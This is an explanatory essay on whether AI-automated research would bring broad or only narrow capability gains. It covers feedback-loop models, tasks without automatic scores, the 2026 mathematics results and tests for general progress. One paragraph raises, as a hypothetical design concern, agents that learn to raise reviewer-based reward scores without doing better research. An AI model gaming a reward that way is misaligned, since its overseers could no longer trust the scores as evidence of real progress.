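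Broad capability accelerates too only if the gains in efficiency keep reaching it. The "passthrough" here is the percentage by which broad capability rises when efficiency rises by 1 percent. Cunningham and colleagues add a term, written *s* here, for the percentage by which the passthrough itself changes with each 1 percent rise in efficiency:

direct loop + loop through narrow capability + *s* > 1

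Suppose each loop has a strength of 0.6, as in the earlier example with full automation. Their total is 1.2, so efficiency accelerates. If *s* is −0.3, the total for broad capability is 0.9, so its growth slows. The table shows both after ten doublings of efficiency, if the passthrough starts at 1.

| | At the start | After ten doublings of efficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Efficiency | 1 | 1,024 |
| Growth rate of efficiency | 1 | 4 |
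| Passthrough | 1 | 1/8 |
| Broad capability | 1 | 18 |
| Growth rate of broad capability | 1 | 1/2 |

Efficiency is growing four times as fast as it was at the start, while broad capability is growing half as fast as it was. If the passthrough from efficiency to broad capability kept falling at this rate, broad capability would never exceed about 28 times its starting level, however efficient the algorithms became.

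The passthrough might fall because some fields have too little data. Ordinary scaling could be enough for AI to surpass people at optimising algorithms, where each experiment produces new data, but not in other practical fields that lack the examples it needs. Cunningham and colleagues find this plausible, since computers already outperform people at many well-defined optimisation problems.

Their best guess from existing measurements, however, is that *s* is close to zero. Scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index have risen in a nearly straight line with each tenfold increase in training compute, which gives no sign of a falling passthrough. But the index consists of benchmarks, which tend to test tasks that are easy to grade, so it could easily fail to show if progress were becoming narrower.

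Cunningham and colleagues also call the split between narrow and broad a strong simplification. A narrow acceleration would probably cover many easily checked tasks, including much of mathematics and programming. They can imagine breakthroughs in computational chemistry alongside slow progress in messier fields. Chan and colleagues likewise think AI could become superhuman in mathematics or hacking long before it became superhuman in general, which would give society more time to respond. The extra time would do little to address the risk from hacking itself.

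Efficiency gains alone could also let companies use AI in far more places, even if it never learned to do anything new. Genewein and colleagues estimate that the computing cost of running a fixed AI workload will fall at least fourfold a year. At that rate, work that costs $1 billion today would cost about $1,000 in ten years.

### Unlimited efficiency and tasks without a score

As with METR's time horizon, one measure of AI can go to infinity while a broader one stays finite. Ord considers what would happen if software became so efficient that a company had, in effect, unlimited computing for training and running its models. Many problems would become easy. But much recent progress has come from reinforcement learning on tasks where a program can check the answer, and Ord doubts that today's methods would work as well on other tasks. A program can check a proof, but it can't tell whether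 a school reform was wise, which people may still disagree about 20 years later. So AI might remain worse than people at some intellectual work even after a singularity in efficiency.

The opposing argument is that current methods don't have to be enough, because an automated research workforce could look for ways to learn from unclear or delayed feedback, just as it looks for faster training code. Cunningham and colleagues describe how this could happen by accident. An AI trying to raise a benchmark score might discover an algorithm that learns from very few examples and keeps updating its weights while in use. That algorithm could then help with almost any task.

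Kirgis and colleagues' experiment hints at one way to do it. Their AI reviewers recognised many faults that the agents couldn't fix. If AI can judge research better than it can produce it, a company could use AI reviewers' verdicts as a score for reinforcement learning. But both papers in the experiment were bad, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have looked just as good. Somebody would have to show that the reviewers also recognise excellent work, and that agents couldn't learn to get higher scores without doing better research.

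Some feedback also takes time to collect, whatever the learning method. Chan and colleagues point out that agents can quickly test whether a change to AI software helps, whereas biologists may need slow, noisy and expensive experiments. A more efficient learner would need fewer of those experiments but would still have to wait for their results.

Genewein and colleagues describe four routes from AGI to artificial superintelligence, by which they mean a system more capable than large organisations of people:

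- Developers could scale up AGI with more computing power.
- Researchers could find a new approach to AI.
- Large groups of AI agents could achieve together what none of them could alone.
- AI could improve AI recursively.

The routes can run in parallel, and progress on one can help another. For instance, automated research could find the new approach, and cheaper models would allow larger groups of agents.

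All four routes start from AGI, though, so they don't explain how a narrow research system would become general. The second comes closest to explaining this, because Ord's hard cases seem to require a new approach. But faster research wouldn't necessarily find one soon. If AI research speeds up tenfold, but mostly on problems where results can be scored, the search for methods that work without a score might hardly speed up.

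### What the mathematics results show

In 2026, AI solved mathematical problems that people had failed to solve for decades. Genewein and colleagues list, among other results, a proof about the equations of fluid flow and a proof of a conjecture about the limits of quantum computers. AI also refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which held that a basic logic problem called 3-SAT can't be solved much faster than by trying every possibility. Lance Fortnow's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (October 2026) reports that a computer has checked the proof. In *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (October 2026), Anthropic reported that its model had found the core algorithm for a second refutation without human input.

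These mathematical results make it very hard to argue that AI can't have original ideas. They also weaken one interpretation of Kirgis and colleagues' experiment, that agents simply lack creativity. Some of the difference may be due to ability, since the mathematical results came from newer models, some of them unreleased. But mathematics also gives a model a reliable way to find out that it is wrong, which the agents in that experiment didn't have.

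OpenAI's math results show why quick checking matters. Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (October 2026) reports that the company gave a model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt, and that the model solved or made progress on 372 of them, or about 9 percent. That is an impressive result if the attempts can be checked quickly. If each attempt took a working day to judge, one expert would need about 16 years to check them all.

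Even in mathematics, checking wasn't fully automatic. About 45 percent of the papers came with proof code that a computer could verify, according to the Xena Project's *...and the proof is checked in Lean* (November 2026). OpenAI withdrew three of its 722 manuscripts the next day because of a sign error.

Success in mathematics shows some breadth. Number theory and fluid dynamics require different knowledge, and neither is AI engineering. If the same model became better at both and at training code, its progress would extend beyond AI research. But developers train models heavily on mathematics because the answers are checkable, so Cunningham and colleagues' narrow acceleration would probably include mathematics. The results are strong evidence that AI can go beyond what people know in fields with a reliable way to check answers, but weak evidence about other fields.

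### What would show that progress is general

The best evidence that automated AI research produces general intelligence would be improvement on tasks outside AI research that nobody trained the model on or built an automatic score for. Epoch AI has begun to collect tasks of roughly this kind from its own staff's work. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) judged models on tasks such as graphic design and planning research projects, using the standards Epoch applies to human work. The top models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 65 percent on average.

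A month later, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models, including the two ranked highest on the Epoch Capabilities Index. None met the standard Epoch sets for employees, so a high index score doesn't guarantee work that an employer would accept. Epoch is a small AI research organisation, so its tasks don't represent nursing, teaching or most other jobs.

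These scores measure how good the models are, but showing progress requires comparing scores over time. Even a large rise wouldn't show that AI had caused it, because companies also buy chips and pay people to write new training examples. To isolate AI's contribution, a company could train two models with the same chips and data, one using the best methods from a year ago and the other adding the methods AI had found since. Practitioners in several fields would then grade both models' work without knowing which model produced it.

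If the practitioners clearly preferred the second model's lesson plans, diagnoses and contracts, the year's AI-driven gains were general, at least across those fields. To show that general progress was also accelerating, the company would have to repeat the comparison and find larger gains each year.

The technique in Epoch's experiment shows why the outside tasks matter. *Denser ≠ Better*, a later study, found that the technique can help a model specialise faster in the field it is training on. But it didn't prevent the model from forgetting earlier skills, and performance could collapse on unfamiliar kinds of problems. An agent that had rediscovered the technique would have passed Epoch's test with a method that can make a model narrower.
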